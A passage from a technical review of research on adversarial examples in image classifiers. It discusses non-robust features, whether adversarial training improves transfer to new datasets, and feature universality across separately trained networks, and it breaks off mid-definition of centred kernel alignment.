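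Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten provably stable features from a robust linear classifier. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the random-target images classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and other stable features might have leaked more. The same procedure on the shifted set gave 6.81%, which is below chance because the stable features there strongly indicate the wrong category. The 43.7% accuracy from the shifted set is therefore much better evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher 63.3% from the random-target set.

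### Ensembles and containments

Few people can picture a useful feature that is invisible. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for examples among linear features. For a linear feature f with pixel weights a, scaled to variance 1, and a Euclidean budget ε, the robust usefulness defined by Ilyas and colleagues splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}}$$

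The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most that a perturbation can reduce it. The square root is the standard deviation of the weighted total over real images. If the total varies little from image to image, even a small perturbation is large relative to that variation, so the feature is fragile.

Goh applied this to trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which the pictures vary. Directions made of fine detail were both less useful and less stable, and no single direction was both clearly useful and fragile. But he could build useful, fragile features in two ways. An ensemble adds up many fragile directions, like the 900 weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. A containment mixes a stable, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, such as sky colour with fine noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition has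 this loophole.

Engstrom and Ilyas's group accept that the field needs a better definition, but they point out that containments can't explain the shifted set. If the features were containments, the perturbation would change only the noise. The sky would still belong to the original category, and a new network would learn to connect it with the wrong label. That network would fail on ordinary test images, but the network actually trained on the shifted set classified 43.7% of them correctly. Ensembles remain a plausible explanation.

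### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to find perturbations that exploit faults in one network only. He trained a network f to attack and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. His search then minimised

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

The first term pushes f towards the target category, and the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions on the correct category. Any pattern that is truly associated with the target should influence those networks too, so the search avoids it. Nakkiran then checked how often the perturbations misled a newly trained network, and repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

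| Perturbations | Mislead f | Mislead a new network | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations misled f almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels and learned nothing about the correct categories. Evidently some perturbations exploit useful patterns and others exploit faults, and which type is found depends on the search method.

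Nakkiran also built a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates black from white even under very large perturbations. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fit 10,000 images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on nearly all test images after a perturbation of 0.01. On this scale, black is −1 and white is +1. The network had been stable after one pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels forces the function to change steeply, much as in Bubeck and Sellke's argument about noise.

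Engstrom and colleagues answer that they never claimed that all perturbations exploit useful features. Their thesis needs only some to do so, because a network with every fault removed would then still be unstable. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but it leaves open how much of the instability comes from useful features. They also argue that their networks followed the invisible patterns more often than the visible ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary perturbations in the maximum norm, the new network followed the visible objects more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%, which makes their result look less general.

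### Learning from mistakes without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, so that it still made many mistakes, and kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, each with the wrong label the network had given it. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test set. In a more extreme case, he had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the labelled clothes then classified handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy.

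Wallace sees both this and the relabelled sets as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. A wrong label still contains information about how the first network sorts images. For instance, if the half-trained network tends to label green pictures "frog", a green picture of a horse labelled "frog" teaches the second network that tendency, which is useful because many frog pictures are green.

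Engstrom and colleagues use the same frog example to argue that Wallace's result is consistent with theirs. The new network can have a different architecture, so what passes between the networks must be features rather than weights. They add that a new network learns nothing useful from Nakkiran's images, even though the labels on those images also match the first network's outputs, so matching those outputs is not enough.

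Distillation could transfer useless behaviour as easily as useful behaviour. Wallace shows this with 32 random points in a plane, each with a random label, so there was no real pattern to learn. A second network trained only on the first one's errors still recovered 23 of the 32 labels. But the relabelled experiment tested the network on new photographs labelled by people, where useless behaviour wouldn't help. Wallace's result makes it much less surprising that a network can learn from wrong labels, though it doesn't undermine the inference that the perturbations carried something useful.

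### Training with other objectives

All these experiments used supervised classification both to find the patterns and to test them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues argue that usefulness for classification is weak evidence that a feature is real, because a classifier can learn to rely on a meaningless mark that someone has planted in its training images. They propose that a real feature should be useful under many types of training objective.

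They used feature inversion to build a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. On each version they trained networks under four paradigms. Supervised classification uses the labels. Contrastive learning rewards a network for giving altered copies of the same picture similar features, masked-image modelling has it fill in hidden patches, and diffusion has it remove noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each network's features, using the rebuilt images and their labels, and tested it on ordinary images. They divided the result by the accuracy of the same paradigm trained on natural images, and took the worst of the four ratios:

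$$\text{cross-paradigm relative usefulness}=\min_{T}\;\frac{\text{accuracy of paradigm }T\text{ on extracted features}}{\text{accuracy of paradigm }T\text{ on natural images}}$$

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features kept 0.645 of the natural accuracy under supervised learning, so the low worst-case figure of 0.134 comes from the other paradigms. That figure may be too high, because the paper also lists 0.074 for contrastive learning on the same dataset. If 0.134 is meant to be the minimum, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

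A real feature can have a low ratio. When Li and colleagues built the non-robust images, they limited the change from the starting picture to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, but set no limit for the robust images. A robust image labelled "frog" therefore shows something like a frog, while a non-robust one may show a truck with a faint overlay. Training a network to fill in hidden patches does little to make it represent the overlay, because the overlay hardly affects the loss. The fine feather texture in the bird example might also fail this test, though it belongs to the bird.

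Faintness can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, this time starting from random noise, and tested the features under all four paradigms on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
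| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Supervised networks reached only 18.71% with the contrastive network's features, even though they have the labels and can pick up faint patterns. They reached 45.60% when Ilyas and colleagues started from noise and used a supervised network's own features. Each set of features worked best under the training method it came from, although the masked-image features did almost equally well under contrastive learning. The training objective therefore affects which fragile patterns a network learns.

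These results narrow the original claim but don't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations computed on one supervised network can teach another to label new photographs, and Li and colleagues got the same kind of result under supervised learning. The comparison with a planted mark also goes too far, because ordinary test images would lack the mark, whereas the non-robust patterns help networks label unaltered test images. Li and colleagues do undermine the idea that these patterns are in the data and equally available to any learner. The patterns may depend on both the images and the training objective, which fits the philosopher Cameron Buckner's suggestion that some of them are artefacts produced by the interaction of data and processing method.

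### How stable the "robust" training set makes a network

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to retest the images rebuilt from robust models. Ordinary supervised training on these images gave a robust accuracy of 18.93% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. Robust accuracy was 12.37% in the maximum norm at 4/255, which is a harsher test because changing every value by 4/255 produces a Euclidean distance of about 0.87.

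The better search therefore lowered robust accuracy by only a few points. The original figures already showed that the stability was limited, since adversarial training kept 70.90% accuracy at the same Euclidean budget. Seemingly minor training choices had more effect than the search. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised robust accuracy at that budget from 8.24% to 19.49%.

The stability almost disappeared with other learning paradigms. Li and colleagues used a supervised model that was robust in the maximum norm to rebuild the images, then tested networks trained on them against input changes of up to 4/255. Robust accuracy was 3.52% after supervised training, 2.73% after masked-image modelling and 0.23% after contrastive learning. They conclude that filtering the images isn't enough and that the training method has to change too.

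Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found an even larger gap at a budget of 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6% accuracy and ordinary training on the rebuilt images kept 2.0%. Ilyas and colleagues had assumed, but could not check, that the inversion leaves only the robust model's features useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues report that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features, which would make that assumption wrong. The images do affect stability, as the 48.20% accuracy at the smallest budget shows, but nobody has produced a strongly robust network by this method alone.

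### Sorting perturbations by type

Crawford and colleagues also turned Nakkiran's distinction into a measurement. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs, written f̃. For an image x that the attacker changed to x′, they computed

$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, and ρ is its average for pairs of ordinary images from the two categories. A score near 1 means that perturbing the cat image changes the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing it with a real deer would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation has misled only the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbation an adversarial bug.

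For standard models on CIFAR-10, many successful perturbations at small budgets were bugs, while most at larger budgets also affected the other networks. Adversarial training protected well against bugs. An attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to change the features of robust models enough for the attack to succeed.

Randomly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the perturbed images also affected the two types differently. Ordinary perturbations at 16/255 still produced the target label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of the images perturbed this way returned to their correct label. Such changes seem to disrupt faults in a single network much more easily than patterns that several networks share.

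All the copies had the same architecture, training data and objective as the attacked network. A high score therefore shows that a pattern doesn't depend on one network's random start, but a network with a different objective might still not use it, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. A low score doesn't identify the cause of a fault. Possible causes include overfitting and the superposition that Gorton and Lewis blame for instability.

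### Invisible features in medical images

Fragile detail may matter more in medical images than in everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, with perturbations of up to 4/255 in the maximum norm. A network trained only on perturbed images with the target labels reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50%. The effect evidently extends beyond CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

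It is uncertain how much of this accuracy comes from non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues chose the targets at random and didn't run the version with shifted labels, so some stable features may have leaked into the perturbations in the way Goh described. Their images were also only 32 pixels wide, which removes much of the detail a radiologist would use.

Even a leak-free result would not show what the patterns are. A faint pattern in a tissue slide could come from the disease or from the staining method of a laboratory that supplied most of the cancer samples. Either would raise accuracy on test slides from the same source. Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images altered by blur, noise, compression and other changes. In most of the five sets, the accuracy of the networks trained on perturbations fell to slightly above chance. The patterns are therefore unreliable in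 practice, but this test doesn't identify their source, because blur can erase both real signs of disease and traces of the laboratory's staining method.

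## Experiments on whether training for stability improves transfer

Adversarial training could help or hurt a network's performance on new datasets. It teaches the network to do without fragile features, which should help if those features usually fail on altered pictures, as those in the medical images mostly did. But it could hurt if the network loses a fragile feature that transfers well, like the feather texture in the bird example, and relies instead on a stable one that doesn't, like the lake behind the bird.

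### The case for more human-like features

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gave the main reason to expect adversarial training to improve transfer. People give the same answer about a picture after a tiny pixel change, and adversarial training makes a network do the same. Engstrom and colleagues argue that this encourages the network to use features similar to those people use. Designers of convolutional networks had a related aim when they built them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

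They tested the idea with feature inversion, the method behind the rebuilt frog and truck images. They altered one photograph to match the representation of a second. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used a standard ResNet-50, but like the second when they used a robust model. When they limited how much the photograph could change, they couldn't get close to the second photograph's representation in the robust model until the limit was far larger than the one used in adversarial training. Adversarial training had therefore affected how the features respond to changes much larger than those it used.

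Inversion also worked on pictures from categories the robust model had never trained on. When the researchers changed a picture to increase the activation of a single feature in the robust model, recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs appeared. The same procedure on a standard model mostly produced patterns people could not interpret.

These results are good evidence that people can recognise more in robust features, but not that the network uses those features as a person would. A network that relies on the lake also ignores tiny pixel changes, and a lake is easy to recognise. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) still treated the closeness of robust features to human intuition as a hypothesis that needed confirmation.

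### Twelve target datasets

To measure transfer directly, Salman and colleagues trained four ResNet architectures on ImageNet with a range of Euclidean budgets, then fitted linear probes to the frozen features on 12 other datasets. They also tried fine-tuning the whole network, which means continuing to train all the weights on the new dataset. For each dataset they chose the best architecture and budget in one set of runs and measured accuracy in another, so the gains don't come from picking lucky runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on eight of the datasets.

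| Target dataset | Probe, robust | Probe, standard | Fine-tuned, robust | Fine-tuned, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16 | 60.08 | 89.22 | 86.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50 | 81.29 | 98.70 | 97.72 |
| Cars | 51.35 | 44.54 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Aircraft | 44.24 | 38.52 | 86.26 | 86.19 |
| Food | 69.32 | 65.73 | 89.10 | 88.61 |
| Flowers | 92.05 | 91.83 | 96.94 | 97.13 |
| Textures | 70.38 | 70.32 | 77.05 | 76.11 |
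| Pets | 92.08 | 91.92 | 94.36 | 94.43 |

With probes, the robust models were ahead on all 12 datasets, by 21 points on CIFAR-100, 14 on CIFAR-10 and an average of 2.7 on the other ten. Among those ten, the lead was almost zero on flowers, textures and pets. Fine-tuning reduced the largest lead to three points, probably because a network that can change all its weights can learn the features it lacked. Robust models were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects.

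Any gain in transfer is surprising, because robust models are much less accurate on ImageNet, and Simon Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and stability each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases stability at the expense of accuracy. In one architecture, adversarial training with a budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.08% to 97.27%. Among six architectures trained with this budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with Kornblith's finding.

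### Why the best budget depends on the dataset

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. A Euclidean budget of 0.3, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each value by 0.2/255, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. This counts somewhat against the idea that robust features transfer because they are insensitive to changes that people don't notice, since people overlook much larger changes. But larger budgets also reduce accuracy, which may hide some of their benefit.

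Salman and colleagues attribute the differences to how much fine detail each task needs. In their example, the images in one category are entirely black, and those in the other are black except for one pixel of brightness δ. A standard model's features should separate the categories however small δ is. A robust model has learned to ignore changes up to ε, so it will tend to miss the difference if δ is smaller than ε. Telling similar aircraft apart may depend on equally faint differences.

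CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the experimenters enlarged them to ImageNet size, 224 pixels wide, before passing them to the networks. Each original pixel becomes a block of about 7 by 7, so the Euclidean distance between two pictures grows roughly sevenfold. The perturbation budget ε stays the same, so a robust model can ignore changes up to that size and still tell the categories apart.

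To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 datasets to 32×32 and enlarged them again. The curves relating accuracy to budget had differed widely before, but now nearly all of them resembled those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So the large gains on CIFAR probably come more from its low resolution than from what its pictures show. Pictures enlarged from 32×32 lack the fine detail that standard features partly depend on, and robust models have already learned to do without it. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude stand-in for the detail a task needs. Resolution also can't explain the gains on cars and aircraft, where the pictures kept their detail.

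### Transfer with few labelled images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They took one standard and three robust ResNet-50 networks, retrained different numbers of their last layers on 100 to 25,600 images from each of six datasets, and compared the resulting 14,400 networks. The best robust model, trained against image changes of Euclidean size up to 3, beat the standard model on all six datasets. Its lead was largest with few training images and on the datasets least like ImageNet, which contain house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters.

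All six datasets contain small pictures that the researchers enlarged, so the results have the same weakness as the CIFAR results. Utrera and colleagues also shrank Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, to 32×32 pixels. On these pictures, the robust model scored 83.7% and the standard model 79.1%. When they instead removed the finest detail with a filter, the robust model scored 85.3% and the standard model 80.7%. They take this as evidence that robust models rely more on shape than on texture, but it also fits the simpler explanation that robust models lose less accuracy when fine detail disappears.

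Adding random noise of the same maximum size during ImageNet training also improved transfer, but much less than adversarial training did, so searching for the worst perturbation contributed to the improvement. A single search step worked almost as well as twenty.

Utrera and colleagues then estimated which training pictures most influenced each prediction on CIFAR-10. They used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a given training picture counted for more. For the robust model, the most influential picture had the same label as the test picture 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the standard model. On one picture of a blue car, the robust model was influenced most by another blue car, and the standard model by a red truck. The robust model was only about 5 percentage points more accurate, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The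 robust model's features evidently placed pictures of the same kind closer together, at least on these small pictures.

### Corrupted images

In these experiments, the probes and fine-tuned networks were trained and tested on uncorrupted pictures from the same new dataset. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, used corrupted test pictures instead. They fine-tuned four of Salman's robust ResNet-50 networks, with Euclidean budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, to locate objects or label every pixel. They then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test pictures, including noise, blur and snow, and measured the share of its original score that each network lost.

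On corrupted ImageNet pictures, larger budgets led to larger losses. On the new tasks, the order reversed, and the network with the smallest budget lost the largest share. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training doesn't help a network carry robustness to corruption over to new tasks.

The smaller relative losses don't contradict this conclusion or show that adversarial training produced a better system, because the networks with larger budgets also started from lower scores. If one system fell from 40 to 28 and another from 35 to 26, the second would lose a smaller share, about 26% instead of 30%, but still be worse on damaged pictures. The experiment does show that a network's ranking on corrupted ImageNet pictures can be a poor guide to its ranking after fine-tuning.

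### Why stability can favour the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a reason to expect adversarial training to harm transfer. They analyse a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ. Only the core features determine Y, apart from random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core features are known. With normally distributed data, the average worst-case error has an exact formula:

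$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle)^2\Big]=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here σ_θ is the typical size of the error without perturbations, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖_q is the most that an attacker's perturbation can change the weighted total. The norm q that measures the weights depends on the norm p that limits the attacker, through 1/p + 1/q = 1. Ordinary training only makes σ_θ small, by giving all the weight to the core features. Adversarial training also has to keep the weights small in the norm q, which may make σ_θ larger.

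Suppose Y equals a single core feature, and a spurious feature copies it perfectly in the training data. The model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each feature. Both choices predict perfectly without perturbations, but an attacker can sometimes cause larger errors under one than under the other.

| What the budget limits | How weights are measured | Core feature only | Half on each |
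|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (p = 1) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean size (p = 2) | Root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change (p = ∞) | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

The first two limits cap the combined change across all features. If a model uses both features, the attacker must split the change between them, so each feature changes less. Under the maximum norm, the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so adding the copy gives no protection unless the spurious feature varies more than the core one. If the copy is three times as large, the model can predict Y by giving it a weight of one third, which reduces the attacker's effect on the prediction to a third.

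Real spurious features are imperfect copies, so using them loses some accuracy and is worthwhile only if ε is large enough. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on the spurious features grew with ε under the first two limits. Under the maximum norm, it grew only after they scaled those features up. When they changed the correlations, models that used all the features did worse than models restricted to the core ones.

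A lake covers many pixels and often contrasts strongly with a lawn, so it resembles a large spurious feature. The theorem covers only linear models with features already separated into core and spurious, and nobody has proved it for deep networks.

### Backgrounds in twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested twenty robust ResNets, covering two depths, two norms and five budgets for each norm. One of their five benchmarks, Waterbirds, closely resembles the bird example. Its makers pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the training pictures, but only half of the test pictures, show waterbirds on water or land birds on land. Moayeri and colleagues trained a probe on each network's frozen features and measured how much accuracy fell when bird and background didn't match. The drop was larger than for the corresponding standard model in all ten networks trained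 with the Euclidean norm and in six of the ten trained with the maximum norm.

The ImageNet-9 benchmark replaces each photograph's background with one from the same category or from a random category. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy more in nine of the ten networks trained for stability in the Euclidean norm than in standard networks, which is strong evidence that this training increases sensitivity to backgrounds. For example, accuracy fell by a relative 9.7% in a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% in one trained with a Euclidean budget of 5. Among networks trained for stability in the maximum norm, only five of ten lost more accuracy than standard ones, which is what one would expect if the training had no effect.

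Two other benchmarks measured how much accuracy fell when the experimenters added noise to the object or to its surroundings. Euclidean training made the networks less sensitive to the object, relative to its surroundings, on both benchmarks. Maximum-norm training did so on RIVAL10, which has ten broad categories, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds differ less among a thousand categories, so a smaller perturbation can make one background look like another. That would fit the role of scale in their theorem, but they didn't measure the scale of the backgrounds directly.

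The fifth test measured how much of their clean ImageNet accuracy models kept under two kinds of shift. Robust and standard models kept about the same share on corrupted ImageNet pictures, but robust models kept a smaller share on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, because corruption affects object and background alike, while ObjectNet breaks the usual link between them. However, ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the object's rotation, so the background may explain only part of the loss.

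Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight red or green tint correlated with the label, then trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint predicted the label, the more accurate the networks were under adversarial attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. High accuracy under attack can therefore come partly from a stable cue that doesn't belong to the object.

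### Reconciling the results by type of shift

Differences in what changes in the new domain explain much of the disagreement. Adversarial training discourages networks from using faint features, whether they come from the object or the camera, but leaves large features, whether they come from the object or its surroundings. It should therefore help when the new pictures lack fine detail, as the enlarged thumbnails do, and hurt when large features stop matching the label, as when a waterbird is shown on land. When corruptions damage the object and its background equally, neither effect is obviously stronger, and the robust models in Moayeri's comparison kept about the same share of their accuracy as standard ones.

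The experiments also differ in how the final classifier learns. In Salman's tests, a new probe trains on labelled pictures from the target dataset, so it can learn to ignore backgrounds that don't help there. In Waterbirds, the probe trains on pictures where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and is tested on pictures where it matches only half the time. A robust model could have both better object features and stronger background features. Such a model would do well unless the probe's training examples made the background a useful cue. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but training the Waterbirds probe on an even mix of backgrounds would do so.

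The choice of norm makes the trade-off harder to avoid, because the same choice can improve one kind of transfer and damage another. Utrera and colleagues found that Euclidean training gave better transfer than maximum-norm training on their six datasets. They mention an earlier experiment by Ali Shafahi and colleagues in which a maximum-norm network did worse than a standard one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But Euclidean training also most clearly increased reliance on backgrounds.

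### Whether stability survives a new task

A robust model may transfer well without staying robust. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a limit on how much stability a linear probe can lose. If g(x) is the representation and W contains the probe's weights, then for n pictures

$$\text{adversarial loss}-\text{ordinary loss}\;\le\;C\,L(W)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

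The average on the right is the sensitivity score, which measures how far a perturbation can move the features. L(W) measures the size of the probe's weights, and C depends on the loss function (2 for the usual classification loss). So if perturbations hardly move the features and the probe's weights are small, the probe must be stable too. Calculating the sensitivity score doesn't require labelled pictures or a trained probe.

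Nern and colleagues tested two maximum-norm robust models, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and streets). Each accuracy cell lists the percentage of unperturbed pictures classified correctly, followed by robust accuracy.

| Trained on | New task | Sensitivity of frozen features | Probe | Fine-tuned |
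|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

On ImageNet pictures, the ImageNet network had a sensitivity score of 1.27. The same features were about 12 times as sensitive on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST, where a probe had no robust accuracy. Stability therefore depends partly on the domain, and a feature that is stable on large photographs may not be stable on enlarged thumbnails. This makes the large gains on CIFAR that Salman and colleagues reported harder to interpret, because some of the features that transferred well may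 no longer have been stable there.

Fine-tuning made the CIFAR-100 network more accurate but much less stable. According to Utrera and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues had also found that networks lose robustness as more of their layers change. But fine-tuning made the ImageNet network more stable on the enlarged pictures, and it lowered the sensitivity score on Fashion-MNIST from 53.2 to 9.0. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high sensitivity score before transfer may indicate that the network needs fine-tuning. This is a reasonable guess, but six cases are too few to establish a rule.

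Robustness to ordinary corruptions can fade in a similar way. Yamada and Otani tested networks trained on altered ImageNet pictures. With frozen features, noise cut a standard ResNet-50's score for labelling pixels by 49% and one specially trained network's score by 18%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the standard network lost the smallest share of its accuracy to corruption. After fine-tuning for locating objects and labelling pixels, a Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture and no special training, was the most robust.

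*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets trained with and without labels, and suggests that a network's relative vulnerability carries over to linear probes on other datasets. The loss of accuracy under attack on ImageNet correlated with the loss after probing at 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the attack. The features were still unstable, since even the network that held up best lost 54% under one of the attacks on ImageNet and 56% after probing.

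There is less evidence for large pretrained networks, and it is less encouraging. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) describes a method in which one CLIP network learns stability from another. Compared with a student taught by an ordinary CLIP network, a student whose teacher had been adversarially trained on Tiny-ImageNet was more accurate on Tiny-ImageNet but much less accurate on several other datasets. Adversarial training on one narrow dataset had apparently made the features specific to that dataset, much as Mao's caption method drew CLIP towards ImageNet's categories.

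Adversarial training from the start, on a broad range of tasks, might avoid this problem. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies this idea in a mathematical model. The networks are adversarially trained on many artificial classification tasks. They then receive a few unperturbed examples of a new task and must classify further points without changing their weights. The paper proves that they can do this robustly, while networks with ordinary training can't reach the best possible robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, the data come from simple bell-shaped clusters, and the networks are far simpler than CLIP. Testing the idea on images would require adversarial training on a web-scale collection, and Nern and colleagues suspect that developers of large networks had not adopted such training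 because of its cost.

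## Comparisons between independently trained networks

Transfer and stability tests measure how well a network's features work. Researchers can also check whether a second network, trained separately, learns the same features. If features follow real divisions in the world, separate training runs should produce much the same ones, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Features that depend on accidents of a run, such as the random starting weights, should differ between runs.

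The more two networks have in common, the less their agreement suggests about the world. Two classifiers trained on the same website's bird photographs would probably both learn the camera's compression grid, because it predicts the label in the data they share. Two convolutional networks both start with small local filters, which favour some patterns over others whatever the pictures show. A shared training objective can also produce agreement, since Li and colleagues found that fragile features from one learning paradigm were often nearly useless under another. Networks almost always have something in common, because nearly every image network learns from pictures that people chose to take and keep.

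In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count similar representations across networks among the signs that a theory of training is emerging. They list these similarities alongside common inductive biases, the tendencies of a network design and training method to favour some solutions over others. Such biases could make networks agree even on features that don't correspond to anything in the world.

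### The universality hypothesis and curve detectors

In *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks develop the same features and build them in similar ways. If this is true, a researcher who works out how one network recognises a dog has learned something about all of them.

Their best-known example is the curve detector, a unit that responds strongly to a curved edge at one orientation and weakly to a straight line or a curve that bends the other way. An image network typically has a family of these units that together cover the different orientations. Each one combines units from earlier layers that respond to short lines, with positive weights on the units whose lines follow the arc. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several convolutional architectures, and in networks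 trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's objects.

The change of dataset makes it unlikely that curve detectors come from some quirk of ImageNet. Curved outlines are common in almost any collection of pictures, so it makes sense for a network to detect them. But the networks all used local filters, and Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. Curve detectors also appear in fairly early layers, which Yosinski and colleagues had already shown to be the most general. Networks that share curve detectors could still differ in how they recognize a heron.

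### Two ways to compare representations

Comparing networks unit by unit is slow, and it is often unclear which units to compare. Two networks can have different numbers of units, and one may use several units to compute what the other computes in one. Most researchers therefore run the same pictures through both networks and compare how the two representations arrange the pictures.

The most popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Let R be a table with one row per picture and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's average, and let R′ be the same table for the second network. Then

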